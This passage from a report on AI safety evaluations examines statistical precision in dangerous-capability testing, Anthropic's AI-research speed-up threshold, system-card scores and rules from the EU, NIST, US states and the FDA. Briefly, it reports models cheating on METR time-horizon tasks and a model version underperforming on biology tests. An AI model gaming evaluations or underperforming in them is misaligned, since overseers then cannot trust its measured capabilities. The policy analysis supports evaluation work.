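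Anthropic can reasonably reply that its rule counts only acceleration that AI causes. METR studied the company's internal data from August to October 2026 and estimated that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Counting only 80% of the increase would lower the estimated acceleration to about 1.7 and the upper end of the interval to about 2.0. But METR considers the 80% figure very uncertain, and that uncertainty would widen the interval again.

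METR's estimate, from the same index, was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3. An earlier Anthropic system card had given 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Infobae also reports that, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than they should.

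The day after the release, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold after all. It said it based this decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration, so the company could rely on a forecast when its measurement was inconclusive. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

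### Scores fixed in advance in system cards

Anthropic does name scores in advance for automated tests. The table shows three from the Mythos 5.1 card, all relevant to CB-1.

| Test | Score that counts as notable | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 0.221 or higher | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |

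Anthropic had recently updated the software for the virology questions, and the update reversed the order of two models. Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55, and Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59. The test isn't precise enough to rank these models, but all four scores are so far above 0.221 that the conclusion is the same with either version.

The result on the first long virology task is much closer to the threshold, and another run could easily score 0.79 instead of 0.81. Which side it fell on made no practical difference, because Anthropic already applied the CB-1 safeguards. The card includes 95% bootstrap intervals for the other two tests, but a DNA score based on ten pathogens can't be very precise. Anthropic plans to retire the DNA test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory.

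Anthropic also labelled one result inconclusive. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that the company associates with a higher risk level for harmful manipulation, but the test appeared saturated and used simulated people.

Such reporting lets readers check a developer's reasoning, but it is unclear how common it is. The *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, assessing how transparent they are and how easily outsiders can verify their content. Nobody seems to have counted how many results in current system cards come with a sample size, an interval and a threshold set in advance, so there is little basis for assuming that Anthropic's practice is typical.

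### Expert judgement across several weak results

If no single result is precise enough, a developer can consider all the results together. Batalis argues that evaluations are like laboratory experiments, in which no single one has to answer the whole question. Researchers learn what they can from each one and then run others to fill the gaps.

Several weak results can together provide strong evidence. Suppose a result is three times as likely if a model is safe as if it is dangerous. If both possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, the result raises the probability that the model is safe to 75%. Three such independent results raise it to 96%.

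But independent results are hard to get. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, the expert exercises and several automated tests used an earlier version of the model that had no safeguards and sometimes refused or underperformed on biology tasks. Anthropic believes this made no significant difference. If it did, it would have lowered several results at once, and together they would provide little more evidence than a single result.

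Judgement also lets experts respond to problems nobody foresaw. A fixed rule written before METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol might not have covered cheating on the scale METR found, and applying it mechanically could have led to a verdict based on 11 hours or on 270. People who had read the model's transcripts could see that neither figure was reliable.

The objection to relying on judgement is that a developer never has to say which results would change its mind. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's assessments as "a function of vibes", although he thinks they usually lead to good decisions. He is more concerned that each model is only slightly more capable than the last. If every release seems acceptable because it is a small step, a developer could pass the threshold without any single result looking decisive. The same happens when each new model may be slightly worse than the one before.

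This objection is stronger for CB-2 than for most thresholds because the evidence is imprecise, the developer gains from a favourable answer, and outsiders can't see the full results. Nor can anyone calculate the error rate of an unstated rule. We can work out how often a model exactly at an 85% threshold will pass a 200-item test, but there is no comparable figure for a panel's overall impression.

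Developers could still use expert judgement but set limits on it in advance. For example, Anthropic could state before an exercise that a feasibility score of 6 out of 10 from two graders would count as crossing the CB-2 threshold. Experts could still decide that a lower score was worrying, but they couldn't dismiss a score of 6 or higher.

A limit is not enough unless the developer also says how certain it must be that a result is below it. In the speed-up case, Anthropic set a limit of 2 but did not say how certain it needed to be, so people disagreed about whether an estimate of 1.88 counted as below the limit.

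## What do standards, laws and company policies require?

The main rules for general-purpose AI models largely let developers decide how precise their evaluation results must be. They set no minimum number of test items, maximum margin of error or permitted error rate. Some recommend methods for choosing these figures, while others require only that evaluations be rigorous. The most detailed is a European code that developers can choose to sign.

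### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, sets out one way to meet them. The independent experts who led its drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

Unlike the Act, the Code is not binding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company may show in other ways that it complies with the Act. The Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, according to the same overview, for example by demanding access to a model or ordering a recall.

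Appendix 3 of the chapter requires signatories to evaluate models with "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts:

- **Internal validity:** the results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting, with no flaws in the method that could undermine them.
- **External validity:** the results are a suitable guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
- **Reproducibility:** other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

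The Code mentions statistics only in its glossary, which gives examples of ways to show internal validity, including large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power, and repeated runs under different conditions. It does not define "large enough". Quick tests during development don't have to meet Appendix 3.

The requirement could become stricter even if its text doesn't change. Signatories must use evaluation methods that are at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond accepted best practice. If most evaluators start using power analysis, a signatory that skips it will find it harder to claim it meets this standard.

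The Code also requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, usually in terms of a model's capabilities, and to leave a safety margin when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The margin must account for uncertainties such as weak elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments and safeguards that might fail. But it only has to be "appropriate", and a signatory may express its risk estimate in words such as "moderate", so outsiders may not be able to tell whether the margin is large enough to cover random error.

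Signatories must also tell the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, under what foreseeable conditions their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's biology assessment lacked something similar, a statement of which result would have changed the decision.

### An exemption that depends on benchmark scores

The closest thing in the Code to a statistical rule is its exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models, which developers can release without outside evaluations. One condition is that the model scores no higher than a reference model on any relevant benchmark, "within a negligible margin of error". The reference model is usually an earlier one that passed a full assessment.

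Some allowance for chance is necessary. If results on ten benchmarks are independent, a model exactly as capable as the reference model has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring no higher than it on all ten. But the Code doesn't specify how large the allowance may be.

Suppose a developer treats any increase within the 95% half-width as negligible. If it tests both models on the same items and their results differ on 10% of the items, it would accept an increase of up to 2.8 percentage points with 500 items and 6.2 with 100. As under the lenient rule, the developer could accept a larger increase in a dangerous capability by using a smaller benchmark. The Code partly guards against this by requiring "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors. On a cautious reading, the developer must show that any true increase is negligible, which takes more items.

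### The numbers the Code does fix

The Code contains a few fixed numbers, but none concerns the precision of a score. Signatories must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. If 10% of the items are faulty, five samples have only a 41% chance of including a faulty one. A 95% chance takes 29 samples.

The Code also gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. Signatories must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They must update them sooner if the model's abilities or use change materially, or if new developments undermine the evaluations' external validity. These triggers would probably also cover some cases of leakage. The Code doesn't limit how many times a developer may reuse an evaluation set.

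### Voluntary technical guidance

In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide for people who run automated tests on language models. The guide covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running tests, and analyzing and reporting results. NIST released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. In July the International Network was still citing the initial draft. The statistical study that distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy is a separate NIST publication, AI 800-3.

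The July 2026 best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the NIST draft. The Network's members are the EU and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. It recommends that evaluators use power analysis "where possible" to choose the number of items, run several trials per item and report standard errors or intervals. It also recommends that any baseline a model is compared with, such as human performance, be statistically robust.

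The Network doesn't specify the power or confidence level. Its rule of thumb for splitting a benchmark can also conflict with its advice on power. An evaluator who needs 283 scored items and uses 20–30% of the benchmark for the final score has to start with between 944 and 1,415 items. According to a footnote, though, the absolute size of the tuning set is typically what matters, not its share of the benchmark, so an evaluator who can tune the prompts on 100 items needs fewer than 400 in total.

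The document's scope is a more serious limit. It covers automated tests of what models can do, but not safeguard tests, expert assessments, tests of how models tend to behave or studies of how much a model helps people. It also leaves most questions about testing AI agents to other guides. The least precise results behind recent release decisions came largely from the kinds of tests it leaves out. Nor does it cover how to interpret results, so it gives no rule for deciding whether to release a model.

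Canada's guidance is similar but less specific. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the country's industry ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to report uncertainty, limitations and possible sources of error.

### Company safety policies

The leading developers publish policies that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Each company writes its own policy and can revise it.

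In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as based on flexibility and "strong argument". He concludes that the policy depends mainly on trust, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists two thresholds that the company had updated since its previous report, one for the automation of AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. Both were important in the decision on Mythos 5.2 three months later. Revising a threshold can improve it, and Anthropic disclosed these changes. But the more often a threshold changes, the less it commits the company to a decision in advance.

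Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, as combining automated tests with deeper assessments by experts and outside researchers. In the April 2025 version, the automated tests had "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance to show that a model may have reached a dangerous level. As in other tests of dangerous skills, it is more cautious to compare the threshold with the score's upper bound, not the observed score.

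The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used "alert thresholds", which are meant to show when a model could reach a critical capability before the next round of tests. They leave a safety margin for capability growth between tests, but random error in the results can use up that margin.

Suppose the critical level is a score of 50% and the alert threshold is 40%. A model that solves 9 of 25 tasks scores 36%, which triggers no alert. But the one-sided 95% upper bound on its score is about 52%, so the model might already have reached the critical level. The alert threshold therefore needs a margin for growth in addition to the margin for random error.

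### Company advice to evaluators

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published advice on how to evaluate models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators report the claim they are testing, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation methods and their checks for problems such as cheating. The list does not include a sample size or a confidence interval, so a report based on ten tasks could cover everything on it.

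OpenAI has good reasons for its emphasis. METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 hours when reviewers excluded successes that came from cheating. In hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. Testing more items under the original conditions would not have corrected either problem.

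Even so, a complete report needs both kinds of information. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* offers a very similar list as a foundation for common standards. If standards bodies adopt it unchanged, their standards could leave out random error.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) points out that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means only that it scored better on tests that somebody built. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company's three priorities are that developers define what they want to measure before testing, check AI graders against human judgement, and report uncertainty so that readers can tell real improvements from noise.

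Anthropic also recommends measuring how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Each rate needs a large enough sample of its own. With 500 harmful requests and only 50 harmless ones, a developer could measure compliance with harmful requests well and still know little about how often the model refuses harmless ones.

Reporting uncertainty does not settle a decision by itself, as the dispute over Anthropic's speed-up threshold showed.

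### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law leaves the choice of thresholds, sample sizes and statistical methods to them.

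The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. This could make a voluntary promise about precision enforceable, but it also discourages developers from making one. A company that promises a half-width of at most 3 points risks a fine if it misses the target, and it can avoid most of that risk by promising only "rigorous testing".

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Both mainly require developers to publish frameworks and report safety incidents, not to meet measurement standards. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. If auditors mainly check whether a developer followed its own framework, they can enforce a precision requirement only if the framework contains one.

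The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Under it, six companies promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). They also promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Neither promise specifies how precise an evaluation result must be.

One signatory, Anthropic, says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR will publish its risk assessments. Such access could help evaluators find errors that no confidence interval covers, but it won't make a small study more precise.

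Any standards that follow the accord could cover precision, for example by requiring a written release rule. If they specify only who must check and approve a decision, a company might meet them with a very imprecise result.

### How medical devices differ

Companies usually need the FDA's permission to sell an AI-enabled medical device in the United States. The FDA's guidance is not legally binding, but the agency can reject a device if the evidence is too weak. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that manufacturers plan their study of a device in advance, including the performance goals, sample size and confidence intervals.

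Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested an AI system that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Before the trial, they set goals of more than 85% for sensitivity and more than 82.5% for specificity. Sensitivity was 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). The interval for sensitivity is about twice as wide because only about 200 of the 819 participants in the analysis had the disease.

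The FDA authorised the system. With these goals as thresholds, the specificity result would pass the strict rule, but the sensitivity result would fail because its lower bound is below 85%. If the true sensitivity is 87.2%, a trial would need about 1,560 people with the disease to have an 80% chance of passing the strict rule, or roughly 6,400 participants if the same share had the disease. Planning therefore lets readers compare the result with a goal set before the results were known, but it does not guarantee a very precise result.

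Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes to its software and the tests each change must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Developers of general-purpose models mostly decide for themselves which tests a new version must pass.

| Document | What it requires or recommends on precision | Is it binding? |
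|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety chapter | Rigour; sample size and power are examples | No, but it is one way to comply with a binding law |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Methods for analysis and reporting | No; a draft |
| International Network's document | Methods, including power analysis where possible | No |
| Company safety policies | Thresholds that the company chooses | Mainly on the company, which can revise them |
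| OpenAI's advice to evaluators | Test conditions and validity checks; no sample size or interval | No |
| Anthropic's advice on evaluations | Reporting of uncertainty | No |
| State laws | Mainly publication and incident reports; audits in Illinois | Yes |
| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | No |
| FDA device guidance | A method: goals, sample size and intervals planned in advance | No, but most devices need the FDA's permission |

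### Should the rules fix numbers?

A fixed requirement would make release decisions easier to check. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an online essay from June 2025, argues that developers usually don't explain why their results show that a model is safe. If a rule set the permitted error and the smallest increase in risk an evaluation must be able to detect, outsiders could see whether a study was large enough. The developer also couldn't choose a lenient standard after seeing the score.

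Fixed numerical requirements would also help outside evaluators. NPR describes an unequal relationship between evaluators and the companies they assess, in which evaluators have no uniform rules and may have conflicts of interest. An evaluator who wants 500 test items when the developer offers 50 would have a stronger case if they could cite a published minimum.

The main difficulty is that general-purpose models have no single use. The eye-disease system has one task, a defined group of patients and an accepted way of finding the right answer. A general-purpose model may write software, give medical advice and help with laboratory work. A maximum half-width of 5 points would be stricter than necessary for a customer-service assistant that scores 98% when the threshold is 85%, but far too loose to show that a failure occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 requests.

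A second objection is that precision can create false confidence. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can show that a model has at least a certain level of capability, but cannot establish an upper limit. If so, a narrow interval below a danger threshold shows only that the model scored low under the conditions the evaluators tried. This is a strong argument against treating a statistical bound as proof of safety, but a weaker one against requiring a bound, because an imprecise test has the same problem and more random error.

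A fixed limit on the half-width could also change which tests developers choose. Thousands of multiple-choice questions would meet the limit far more cheaply than a laboratory trial with several hundred people, even if the trial was more relevant. The International Network warns that automated grading already favours abilities that machines can easily score. A precision requirement without a validity requirement would make this worse.

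The science of evaluation is also changing quickly, so a numerical requirement written for today's tests could soon be out of date. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) calls the discipline of evaluating frontier AI young, and the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told NPR that results have more sources of variance when evaluators test groups of interacting AI systems rather than single models. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), NIST's draft AI 200-2 gives organisations a method for building their own evaluations instead of one-size-fits-all tests.

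*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that, instead of setting fixed numbers, regulation should require developers to state and justify the main assumptions behind their evaluations. These include the assumptions that the test tasks are good proxies for the real danger and that the evaluators brought out the model's full abilities. The paper acknowledges that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well.

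Regulators could likewise require the developer to state the permitted error, the margin and the number of items before the run, and to explain why they suit the decision. The developer could still choose weak figures, so someone else would need the power to reject them, as the FDA can with a medical device. For general-purpose models, this is probably better than setting one number for every test, because it lets others challenge the developer's choices and allows for different risks needing different precision.
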